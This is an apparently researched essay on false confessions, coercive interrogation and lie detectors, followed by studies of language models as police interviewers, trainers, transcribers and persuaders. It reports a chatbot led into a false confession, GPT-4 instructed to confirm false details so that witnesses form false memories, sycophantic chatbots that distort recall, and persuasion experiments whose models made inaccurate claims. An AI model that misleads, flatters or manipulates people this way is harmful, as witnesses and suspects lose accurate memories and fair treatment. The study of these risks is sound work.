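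The detectives also used the CVSA on two of Michael's friends. They kept Joshua Treadway, 15, up all night for a 13.5-hour interrogation. McDonough took over at about 3 a.m., ran the test and repeatedly refused to let him sleep. When Joshua finally said that the other friend, Aaron Houser, had given him the murder weapon, McDonough told him he had "passed". In a later 12-hour interrogation, Joshua gave a detailed confession that contradicted both itself and other evidence. McDonough told Aaron that the device showed he was definitely involved, but Aaron maintained his innocence for 9.5 hours. Prosecutors charged all three boys with murder.

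In December 1998 a judge excluded most of the boys' statements. The following month, during jury selection, a laboratory reported finding Stephanie's blood on the shirt that police had taken from Tuite a year earlier. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the boys. A jury convicted Tuite of voluntary manslaughter in 2004, but an appeals court overturned the verdict and a second jury acquitted him, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Transient acquitted in 1998 slaying of Escondido girl, 12* (2013).

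The boys' innocence does not depend on Tuite's guilt. In May 2012, a judge who had reviewed all the evidence, including dozens of hours of video, declared the three factually innocent, according to KPBS's *Michael Crowe Found ‘Factually Innocent’ In Sister’s Murder* (2012).

The families had sued the two cities, the detectives, the psychologist and the company behind the CVSA, among others. The trial judge dismissed nearly all the claims, partly because nobody had used the boys' statements at a trial, and the Treadways gave up. The Ninth Circuit revived the other families' main claims in January 2010. It held that using coerced statements in pre-trial hearings was enough for a lawsuit, and that the interrogations of Michael and Aaron violated due process because they "shock the conscience". The court based the due process ruling on the hours of isolation, lies and threats inflicted on minors,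 not on the device's inaccuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear McDonough's appeal a year later.

The Crowes settled for $7.25 million in October 2011, according to KPBS's *$7.25 Million Settlement Reached In Stephanie Crowe Murder Case*, and a source put the Housers' settlement at about $4 million. The cities' insurer paid, and the defendants did not admit liability.

### Experiments with false evidence

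Case histories cannot show whether a suspect would have confessed without the false evidence, so researchers have run experiments that vary the evidence and keep everything else the same. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, Kassin and Kiechel (1996) asked 75 students to type letters at a fast or slow pace and warned them not to touch the ALT key, because it would crash the computer. The computer then crashed on its own, and the experimenter accused the students of pressing the key. For half of them, someone posing as a fellow participant claimed to have seen them press it.

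Of the participants who typed slowly and faced no false witness, 35% signed a confession, and none seemed to believe they had pressed the key. Of those who typed fast and faced a false witness, all signed, and 65% later told another person that they had pressed it. The false witness was most persuasive when participants had been typing too fast to be sure what they had done.

Pressing a wrong key is an easy mistake and not a crime. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) made a more serious accusation and put money at stake. Students played a quiz in which they took fake money from a "bank" after a correct answer and returned some after a wrong one. Hours later, an experimenter accused them of taking money when they should have returned it. The experimenter told half of them that a video proved this. The others saw a video in which the researchers had replaced the green tick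 on the student's screen with a red cross. Anyone who signed the confession would lose their £6 payment.

The first experiment accused each student of one wrongful taking and the second of three, which other volunteers had rated as less plausible. Each group had 15 students. A hidden recording of a conversation with a supposed fellow participant showed whether they believed the accusation:

| Accusation and evidence | Signed | Fully believed it | Partly believed it |
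|---|---|---|---|
| Once, told of a video | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Once, saw the video | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Three times, told of a video | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Three times, saw the video | 14 | 11 | 2 |

Being told that a video existed was enough to make nearly everyone sign. Seeing the video had more effect on whether students believed the accusation than on whether they signed, especially when the accusation was harder to accept. But few students formed detailed false memories, and only three of the 60 described how they had come to take the money.

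The study had no group that faced the accusation without any evidence, so it can't show how many students would have signed without it. Students also had little to lose by signing, since those who refused had to see a professor who, they were told, would probably withhold the £6 anyway. And they could put the error down to carelessness, an explanation that isn't available to someone accused of stabbing a sister.

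These experiments included only innocent people, so they cannot show whether a tactic also draws confessions from the guilty. Russano and colleagues (2005) therefore gave some participants a real chance to cheat. Each solved problems alone and with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. In the guilty group, the partner asked for help with a problem that they were supposed to solve alone. The experimenter then accused both guilty and innocent participants of cheating. Some heard excuses that minimised the offence, some were offered a lenient deal, and some received both:

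| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% |
| Lenient deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

Both tactics produced more confessions but made a confession weaker evidence of guilt. Guilty people were almost eight times as likely as innocent people to confess when neither tactic was used, but only twice as likely when both were.

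Experiments on false lie-test results have measured cheating rather than false confessions. In *The Lie Deflator*, Peleg, Ayal and colleagues (2019) gave people a chance to cheat for money, a mock polygraph test with a randomly chosen verdict, then another chance to cheat. In the first of three studies, people cheated less after either verdict, but not in the control group. An arbitrary result can therefore change behaviour, but cheating less is not the same as confessing to something one did not do. A closer test would use the cheating experiment, tell a random half of the participants that they had failed a lie test, and compare confession rates among the guilty and the innocent.

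Sensors might be more useful for checking a confession than for obtaining one. Geven and colleagues (2020) accused 83 people of cheating and then measured their bodily reactions to correct and incorrect answers. Those who had confessed truthfully reacted more strongly to the answers they had obtained by cheating, but false confessors did not. In a criminal case, this would work only if the police had kept the relevant details to themselves. Garrett (2010), in *Substance of False Confessions*, found that all but two of the exonerated people he studied had given accurate details of the crime, which they had probably learned from the police. These false confessors might react to those details much as a guilty person would.

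### What low-stakes admissions can show

Laboratory experiments show that false evidence can make healthy, well-rested people accept blame within minutes. Researchers can also use these experiments to compare tactics. However, the experiments do not show what percentage of murder suspects would falsely confess, because the conditions differ from those of real interrogations. A suspect has far more to lose than a student does, which makes a false confession less likely, but also faces hours of pressure that no ethics committee would allow, which makes one more likely.

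*False Confessions* (2025), a critical review posted by the firm that teaches the Reid technique, argues that students in staged exercises do not experience the pressures of a serious investigation. This is a good reason not to apply the laboratory percentages to police work, but it is not evidence that real interrogations produce fewer false confessions. The Crowe recordings show how intense the pressures of a real interrogation can be.

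In an even more artificial case that drew attention in 2026, Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent a weekend accusing ChatGPT of hacking his accounts and messaging his contacts, which it could not have done. According to The Intercept, threats and bargaining did not get the chatbot to confess. Heaton then falsely claimed that a real OpenAI employee had told him of a flaw in the code, and he reworded a confession until ChatGPT agreed to it. The final text said that OpenAI's investigation had found one of its systems responsible and that the chatbot accepted this conclusion.

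Kassin asked who could be safe from false confession if even a chatbot, which does not suffer from stress or fatigue, could be led into one. But Heaton's exercise is weak evidence about human suspects because ChatGPT did not experience stress, fatigue or fear of prison. It is also trained to be helpful, so it may accept a false premise more readily than a person would. The exercise was a single informal trial, and the statement Heaton obtained mainly accepted the findings of an investigation he had invented.

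In *A Chatbot’s False Confession*, Knox (2026) recognised tactics that Italian police had used on her in 2007, when they questioned her for 53 hours over five days about her roommate's murder. The interrogators' tactics were similar, but this does not show that a chatbot and a frightened 20-year-old give in for the same reasons.

### What exonerations reveal about frequency

Ankney's *False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* reports that the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, had recorded 3,475 exonerations since 1989 by February 2024, and that 438 of them (13%) involved false confessions. Kassin and colleagues report higher shares in other collections, with nearly 30% for American DNA exonerations and 37% for the first 136 cases in a new European registry. The DNA figure also counts cases in which a co-defendant's false confession implicated the exonerated person.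 In all three collections, the share is higher among homicides, where police have more reason to press for a confession.

These are shares of known wrongful convictions, not of confessions, and many false confessions never reach the registries. Michael Crowe would not count, for example, because prosecutors dropped the charges before trial. The registries would also exclude someone who falsely confessed and is still in prison, or who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and never had the case re-examined.

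Earlier collections of cases drew the opposite criticism, that they included guilty people. In *The Guilty and the "Innocent"*, Cassell (1999), an American law professor, examined court records and argued that two leading researchers, Leo and Ofshe, had relied too heavily on news reports and other secondary accounts. If some of the people they counted as false confessors were guilty, those interrogations had produced true confessions. The objection is much weaker when DNA excludes the confessor or the supposed murder victim turns up alive.

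*Polygraph testing abuses in National Registry of Exonerations false confession cases* identified 56 exonerated people who had taken a polygraph test during interrogation and falsely confessed. The files gave the examiner's conclusion in 36 cases, and it was correct in only eight. Yet police told all but one of the suspects that the test had shown deception. They must therefore have told at least seven innocent people that they had failed a test they had passed. A more accurate polygraph would not have helped in those cases, because police misreported the result.

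An innocent suspect who passes a polygraph and goes home has no false confession to be exonerated from. The sample therefore leaves out many of the test's successes, and the eight correct results out of 36 do not measure its accuracy. *Polygraphs and 215 Wrongful Conviction Exonerations* (Bonpasse, 2013), published in the journal *Polygraph*, examined a broader set of cases and called the test an excellent guide to the truth. However, exonerations are an unusual group of cases and cannot show how accurate the test is in ordinary investigations.

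### How many true confessions for each false one?

Police have a serious argument for using a lie detector that suspects believe in. Guilty people also dread the machine, and the drug users in the Oklahoma jail denied drug use less often when they thought a computer was checking them. A true confession can solve a case that has little other evidence. Cassell adds that when police fail to get one, an innocent person may remain under suspicion for the crime. He concludes that how often these "lost" confessions occur relative to false ones is a critical issue.

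Whether the tactic is worth using depends on the confessions it adds. Suppose that *g* is the share of guilty people among the suspects who face it, and that it raises the confession rate by *a* among the guilty and by *b* among the innocent. Then

extra true confessions per extra false one = *g* / (1 − *g*) × *a* / *b*

In the cheating experiment, minimisation raised the confession rate by 35 percentage points among the guilty and 12 among the innocent. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, that is about three extra true confessions for every extra false one. Adding a lenient deal to minimisation raised the rate by another 6 points among the guilty and 25 among the innocent. That is about four extra false confessions for every extra true one, though an interrogator would notice only that more people were confessing.

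How many true confessions would justify a false one is a moral question. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. By that standard, minimisation would have to add more than ten true confessions for each false one. If it worked on suspects as it did on the students, at least 77% of the suspects would have to be guilty for it to meet that standard. The standard is rough, since some false confessions do not lead to a conviction and some true ones confirm what other evidence already proves.

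If police use an inaccurate lie detector to choose whom to confront, it is harder to get many true confessions for each false one. In the lenient test of the CVSA in the jail, the device flagged 14 liars and 38 truthful men. For that group to produce ten true confessions for every false one, the liars would have to be 27 times as likely to confess as the truthful men. In the cheating experiment, the guilty were between two and eight times as likely to confess as the innocent, depending on the tactics.

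No one has measured the ratio of true to false confessions, and Kassin and colleagues consider the exact frequency of false confessions unknowable. Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018), in *A true denial or a false confession?*, list 170 true confessions and 8 false ones from Swedish and Polish case files. These numbers reflect how they chose the files, because they included only cases with overwhelming independent evidence and left out well-known false confessions. The figures are also unclear, because the study's four categories add up to 368 statements although it describes only 89 transcripts.

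Police experience cannot settle the matter either, because an officer who believes a false confession remembers it as a success. Beyer (2017), in *False Confessions from the Viewpoint of Federal Polygraph Examiners*, reasonably points out that researchers have relied on students and proven false confessions. A better study would draw a random sample of recorded interrogations, with and without a lie test, and include suspects who never confessed. Researchers could then compare what the suspects said with DNA or other physical evidence collected independently. That would give a ratio for crimes that leave such evidence, but not for the cases in which police depend most on a confession.

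## Language models as interviewers, prompters and trainers

False confessions show how much a questioner can shape what people say, and even what they believe they did. Questioners can influence witnesses in the same way, often without pressure. An LLM could question the person directly, suggest questions to an officer, turn the recording into a transcript or summary, or play a suspect for officers in training. These roles carry very different risks. A chatbot that questions a witness can change the witness's memory, a risk that doesn't arise when an AI plays a suspect, because it speaks only to trainees.

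### What police use in late 2026

Record-keeping is the only one of these roles that police have clearly adopted. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a British government letter to a member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) wrote that some forces were using automated transcription to process interviews and other recordings faster. Hertfordshire Constabulary has piloted software that drafts witness statements. In the United States, officers can have an LLM draft a police report from body-camera audio, as Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*.

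No police force in either country appears to have announced that an LLM questions its witnesses or suspects. According to the UK Government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*, AI can help sort calls to the non-emergency number, 101, but the government does not currently support its use to answer emergency calls. An American company offers police departments AI personas for use online, according to Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026), but using them is closer to undercover work than to interviewing.

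Live prompting is also still a proposal. Milne and May, who research investigative interviewing, wrote in The Conversation in 2026 that chatbots could "in theory" conduct first interviews with witnesses, and that software could remind officers to ask open questions. They said both uses need more research. They also named two avatar systems that could train officers, EchoMind and Innsikt.

These uses could spread quickly in England and Wales. In June 2026 the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools (Science & Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that each chief constable decides which tools to deploy (*Police*, 2026). A single force could therefore introduce an AI interviewer before the others agreed it was safe.

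### A robbery video and a chatbot that confirmed false details

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI interviewers, and its results are a reason for caution. In the experiment, 200 online participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop, then played a short game of Pac-Man. Afterward, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail, and the other 50 were not questioned. One question was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

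Fifty people answered these questions on an online form. Another 50 typed their answers to a scripted chatbot, which moved on to the next question after each answer. The last 50 answered a generative chatbot, built on the LLM GPT-4, which asked the same questions but also commented on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The test included questions about the false details, answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory, however hesitant.

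| How people were questioned | False memories the same day | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each percentage is the average share of the five false details that a person accepted. So 36.4% means an average of 1.8 false memories per person, not that 36.4% of people were misled.

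Because the groups differ by one step at a time, the table also suggests what caused the false memories. Leading questions on a form added 0.54 false memories per person compared with no questioning. Putting the same questions in a chat window added another 0.26, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.59). The generative chatbot's comments added a further 0.48, a modest effect (*d* of about 0.4). The three steps together had a large effect (*d* of about 1.2), but nearly half of the increase in false memories came from the leading questions, which need no AI.

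The false memories from the generative chatbot lasted the week, and the people it had questioned were still more confident in their false memories than people who had not been questioned. However, the ratio of the chatbot group's false memory rate to the unquestioned group's fell from more than three to less than two. Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the other groups came to confuse the video with later suggestions or their own imagination. The first memory test may have contributed, since it mentioned the false details to people who had never heard of them.

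GPT-4 misled participants on the researchers' instructions. They had told it to confirm an answer that matched either the truth or the false detail, and to describe contrary answers as out of line with the evidence or with what most people had said. When one participant wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. An officer who did the same to a witness would be using something close to a false-evidence ploy.

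The experiment therefore tested a badly designed interviewer. No group faced a GPT-4 interviewer that asked neutral questions and gave no opinions, so the results cannot show how a well-designed one would perform. No group faced a human officer with the same script either, and that officer might have misled people just as much or more.

### Misinformation and flattery

In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), which the MIT Media Lab summarises, 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and some did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more, so conversation can make false information more memorable than plain text does. But the researchers again built the chatbot to mislead, and remembering an article is quite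 different from remembering a robbery.

A chatbot that nobody has told to mislead is the more practical concern. LLMs often agree with their users whether or not the users are right, a tendency known as sycophancy. Milne and May report from their continuing research that people recall events less accurately, and make more errors, after dealing with a sycophantic AI that validates and elaborates on their accounts. They have not yet published figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the finding holds up, it will matter because an officer reading the transcript might take a reply such as "That's right, and it's an important detail" for politeness and not notice anything wrong.

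### Interviewing children about a video

Experiments with children have given more favourable results. Children are especially suggestible, and a child's account is sometimes the only evidence of abuse. Guidelines therefore recommend open invitations such as "Tell me what happened" and advise against questions that supply an answer. Even trained interviewers often fail to follow them. An LLM does not get tired or upset, so it might do so more consistently.

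In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and university students as interviewers of 78 children aged six to eight. Each child watched a short video of a man and a child playing a game that involved taking photographs and some harmless physical contact. For 40 of the children, an assistant typed each answer into ChatGPT-3.5 and read its next question aloud. The students interviewed the other 38. The students and the model received almost identical guidelines, and neither had seen the video.

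| Average per interview | ChatGPT-3.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| Different correct details | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Different correct details per question | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| False details | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The model asked half as many questions as the students but obtained about as many correct details. The difference in correct details per question is large (*d* of about 0.95), but early questions usually bring out the most new information, so an interviewer who stops sooner will tend to look more efficient. The model also obtained fewer false details in total, but the number per question did not differ significantly between the two groups.

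The model also did not follow much of its guidance. Its instructions said to always try to use open questions, yet 63% of its questions were closed, such as whether the man wore a hat, compared with 58% of the students' questions. By the researchers' coding, the model asked one fully open question in 40 interviews. Both groups of children reported only about a tenth of the details in the video. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as competent at following best practice, which seems generous. It did about as well as untrained students, and a police force would want to know how it compares with trained interviewers.

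### Better at rapport than at questions

A later study used trained interviewers and separated two parts of the interview. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two experiments, again with children who had witnessed a staged event. In the first, either an LLM or a person wrote the opening questions to put the child at ease, and all the children then answered the same questions about the event. Children who got the LLM's opening questions talked more, gave more detailed answers, and later remembered the event more accurately. The children liked both interviewers equally.

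In the second experiment, every interview opened the same way, and then either the LLM or a trained interviewer wrote the questions about the event. The LLM asked fewer questions and used fewer open prompts than the trained interviewers. It drew out more correct details per question, but the children made more errors about central details. In an abuse inquiry, several correct details about the furniture may not make up for one mistake about who touched whom. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, concludes that AI should support trained interviewers and not replace them.

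Whether a person or an animated avatar questioned the children made no significant difference. A doctoral thesis, *Avatars in child investigative interviews*, similarly found no significant differences between human and avatar interviewers in the amount children recalled or in their suggestibility. The questions seem to matter more than the interviewer's appearance.

The rapport result may not carry over to adults who know they are talking to a machine, and police could hardly hide that from a witness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in written exchanges designed to create closeness quickly. The AI's replies created more closeness than people's replies did, but only when the researchers labelled the AI's replies as human.

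### Suggesting the next question

A model that prompts an officer has an easier job than one that conducts the interview. It needs to suggest only one good question at a time, and the officer can ignore the suggestion. Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*. In one task, GPT-4 and 60 psychologists wrote follow-up questions to 100 written interview excerpts. In the other, GPT-4 conducted 16 live interviews of up to ten minutes with animated child avatars. The researchers compared these with earlier interviews by 32 psychologists and police officers.

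| Task and type of question | GPT-4 | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Written excerpts: open invitations | 67.8% | 5.4% |
| Written excerpts: yes-or-no or either-or questions | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| Live interviews: recommended questions per interview | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Live interviews: other questions per interview | 17.7 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 wrote far better questions than the psychologists when it saw a fixed excerpt, but in live interviews about two thirds of its questions were of the wrong kind, compared with about a quarter of the professionals'. The scoring may explain part of the live result, because software classified GPT-4's questions while people classified the professionals'. The software and human coders agreed on 76.5% of questions. That much disagreement could make the comparison less precise but probably wouldn't reverse it. The professionals also had an advantage because 21 of the 32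 had received feedback during practice interviews.

Järvilehto and colleagues found that GPT-4 interviewed worse when given a long prompt with detailed interviewing protocols, producing long questions with several parts. A short prompt that asked for one open question at a time worked better.

The written task resembles live prompting, and its results are good enough to justify a trial. But no one doing the written task had to listen to a distressed child while reading suggestions on a screen. Officers might also accept a poor suggestion because it came from a machine, or ignore good ones, as many people did with lie-detection software. A trial could give live prompts to half of a group of trained officers during mock interviews, then compare how much each half's witnesses remembered and how many errors those witnesses made.

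### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The robbery experiment makes AI interviewers look dangerous, and the first child experiment makes them look fairly harmless. Their designs explain most of the difference:

| Feature | Robbery experiment | First child experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | The researchers, who added five false details | The LLM |
| What the interviewer knew | True and false details of the crime | Only the general type of event |
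| What followed an answer | Confirmation or contradiction | Another question |
| Comparison | No questioning, a form or a script | Untrained students |
| How researchers counted errors | Later memory test | Details given during the interview |

The most important features are probably whether the interviewer supplies details and whether it judges the answers. ChatGPT-3.5 had not seen the children's video, so it had no details to give away. It could still guess at them, but it could not tell a child that an answer matched the evidence. The robbery chatbot supplied details and judged answers, as it had been instructed to do.

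If an officer pasted the case file into a chatbot to make its questions relevant, the chatbot could mention a detail that the witness had never seen. The witness might then repeat it, and investigators could mistake this for independent confirmation. Human interviewers, who usually know a lot about the case, also leak details, as in the false confessions that Garrett studied. A model given only the witness's own words would avoid this problem but would miss some useful questions.

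The experiments also measured different things. The child studies counted errors during the interview, so they would have missed a false memory that appeared a week later. The robbery study had no human interviewer for comparison, so an LLM could be worse than no questioning and still be better than an average officer.

A fairer experiment would have human and LLM interviewers question witnesses about the same event, randomly vary whether the questions contained false details and whether the interviewer commented on the answers, and test the witnesses' memory a week later. It should also use a current model, which would probably follow an instruction to ask open questions more reliably than GPT-4 or ChatGPT-3.5 did. Following instructions more closely would not have helped the witnesses in the robbery experiment, because GPT-4 was already roughly following its instructions.

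### Practising on suspects who always lie

Using AI to train officers avoids the danger to witnesses, because the AI plays the person being questioned. Officers need practice because instruction alone often fails to change how they interview. However, human role-players are expensive and their behaviour varies.

*Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026) tested AI suspects as a way to teach the Strategic Use of Evidence. In this technique, the interviewer first asks for a free account without revealing the evidence. A guilty suspect who does not know what the police have may deny having been at the scene, while an innocent one has less reason to. The interviewer then reveals the evidence in steps, from vague to specific and from a weak source to a strong one. For example, the interviewer might first mention "information" that the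 suspect was in a certain street, and later camera footage from a particular address. Liars tend to contradict the evidence or change their story to fit it.

The study involved 78 interviewers and 78 mock suspects, all Chinese adults without police roles, with an average age of about 22. A third of the interviewers had no training, and another third had about 20 minutes of written and video instruction. The rest had the same instruction, then practiced for about 30 minutes with two AI suspects, one accused of theft and one of terrorism. GPT-3.5, an older LLM, played both suspects, with instructions to leave things out or deny them until the interviewer presented strong evidence. After each practice interview, an experimenter told the trainee what the suspect had really done and how well the trainee had used the evidence.

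Every interviewer then spent up to ten minutes on a video call with a human suspect who had left a backpack at a train station. The liars had left a bomb in it, and the truthful suspects had simply forgotten it. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Preparation | Correct verdicts | Liars identified | Truthful suspects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 (46%) | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
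| Instruction | 16 of 26 (62%) | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Instruction and AI suspects | 23 of 26 (88%) | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Interviewers who practised with the AI suspects did significantly better than untrained ones (*p* = 0.003). They also did better than interviewers who received only instruction, and this comparison matters more because it shows what the AI added. That advantage of 27 percentage points came from a difference of seven verdicts and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Li and colleagues call it "not particularly robust".

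All of the AI group's advantage over the instruction-only group came from recognising truthful people. This is encouraging because innocent suspects have the most to lose from a mistake, and because practising with two guilty suspects might have made trainees more suspicious. But it is not clear that the AI group learned the technique any better. They revealed evidence in steps no more often than the instruction-only group, and the number of steps did not explain their higher accuracy.

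Li and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned what a typical liar looks like and then believed anyone who did not fit. That worked because the truthful suspects in this experiment were open about nearly everything. With the AI-trained interviewers, they contradicted the evidence 0.15 times on average, while the liars did so 4.46 times (*d* = 1.74). The gap was already large with interviewers who had received only instruction (*d* = 1.24). Real innocent suspects sometimes hide things unrelated to the crime, such as an affair, and trainees who had learned this pattern might think they were guilty.

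Other parts of the design also favoured the training. People assigned to instruction had to pass a comprehension test to stay in the study, but the untrained group did not, which makes the comparison with no training less fair. The AI group had personal feedback and more than twice as much training time as the instruction group, so the AI's contribution is uncertain. The mock suspects could not refuse to answer, though many real suspects do. All the evidence was also genuine. If a real interviewer presented a mistaken fingerprint match step by step, an innocent suspect would contradict it and appear to be lying.

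The AI suspects were not always convincing either. In a check before the experiment, the terrorism suspect admitted what the rules required in only 19 of 32 cases. A newer model would probably follow the role more reliably. Developers could also add honest suspects, secretive innocent ones and suspects who say nothing. The next useful trial would train police officers for equal time with AI suspects, with human role-players or through further instruction, and then test them on people whose behaviour did not follow the training script.

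### Errors in the written record

An LLM can change the evidence without interviewing the witness. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, examined the first version of Hertfordshire's software, which turns recorded interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements and other documents. The statements were harder to read than the average statement written by an officer. The evaluation also raises the problem of hallucinations, in which AI produces inaccurate content.

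Milne and May distinguish factual errors, where the AI states something untrue, from faithfulness errors, where it departs from the material it was given. In an interview record, even a true statement can be a serious error. Suppose a witness reports seeing "something shiny" and the AI summarizes this as "a knife". If the robber did have a knife, the summary is accurate about the crime, but it makes the witness seem to confirm a fact they never reported. A witness who reads the summary before signing it may also start to remember a knife.

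Officers are supposed to catch such mistakes, but checking takes time. Studies have found that AI-written police reports do not save time and can contain errors even after an officer has reviewed them (Fradella and White, 2026, *AI is writing police reports*). The British Ministry of Justice gives an early figure from a pilot with probation officers, whose note-taking time fell by 75%. The two findings are compatible because rough notes of a conversation need less checking than a document that may decide a prosecution. In November 2026, the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies to warn them about the use and disclosure of AI in written narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

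People can check a transcript against the original recording, but only if someone plays it. English courts often have transcripts of suspect interviews read aloud even when a good recording exists, a practice a UK Parliament committee has questioned. A jury that hears only the transcript cannot notice when the software got a word wrong.

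## Persuasive AI and fabricated evidence in custody

A persuasive AI might change what a suspect decides to say, but no published experiment appears to have tested one on suspects in custody or in a close simulation.

The study closest to this topic is a master's thesis by Kambel (2022), *The guilt machine*, in which robots questioned 20 people about a mock theft. The robots used prepared questions that presumed either guilt or innocence. Observers who did not know which kind a robot was using rated suspects as more defensive when the questions presumed guilt, but did not judge them more likely to be guilty. They also thought the robots put more pressure on innocent suspects than on guilty ones. The robots could not invent arguments, and the results concern observers' impressions rather than confessions.

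Research on persuasive AI has mostly dealt with politics and money. Even *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of high-stakes manipulation in three countries, covered public policy, finance and health but not policing.

### What makes a model persuasive

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with human persuaders in a study of 900 people. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information about the other person, and that its odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. These are probably the same result stated two ways, since a 64.4% success rate means odds of 1.81 to 1, which is 81% higher than even odds.

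Personal information mattered much less in a far larger set of experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had LLMs argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points to its effect. Telling it to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

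The models often made inaccurate claims. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

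The same group then tested AI against professional persuaders and competitive debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
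|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

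The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the other party had lied barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05).

### From an opinion to a signature

Someone can sign a confession without believing it, so evidence about whether AI can change what people do is more relevant here than evidence about whether it can change what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second experiment, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with chats about a neutral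 topic.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that obtained the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. Letting the model mix all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and a series of small commitments leading to a larger one, obtained the most signatures. Interrogators also work in steps, turning a first small admission into a full account.

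This separation resembles the difference between compliant and internalized false confessions. A system might get suspects to sign confessions without convincing them of anything, so asking whether they believed what they signed would not reveal the problem.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If confessions work similarly, AI would mainly influence suspects who were already close to confessing. Some would be guilty people who wanted to unburden themselves, but others could be innocent people desperate to go home. People also give up almost nothing by signing a petition, so the 19.7-point effect cannot serve as an estimate for confessions.

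### Do people tell machines more?

There is little evidence that a suspect might also reveal more to a machine because it seems less judgmental. In one study in *Avatars in child investigative interviews*, children described their good and bad experiences to either a person on a video call or an animated avatar. The amount they disclosed did not differ significantly, although girls were less afraid of being judged negatively when they spoke to the avatar.

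Feeling less judged could help a victim describe something embarrassing. It would probably do less for a suspect, who usually fears punishment most and knows the police will read the answers. An innocent suspect with nothing to disclose gains little from a sympathetic listener, but might be less guarded with one and agree to suggestions more easily.

### What custody would change

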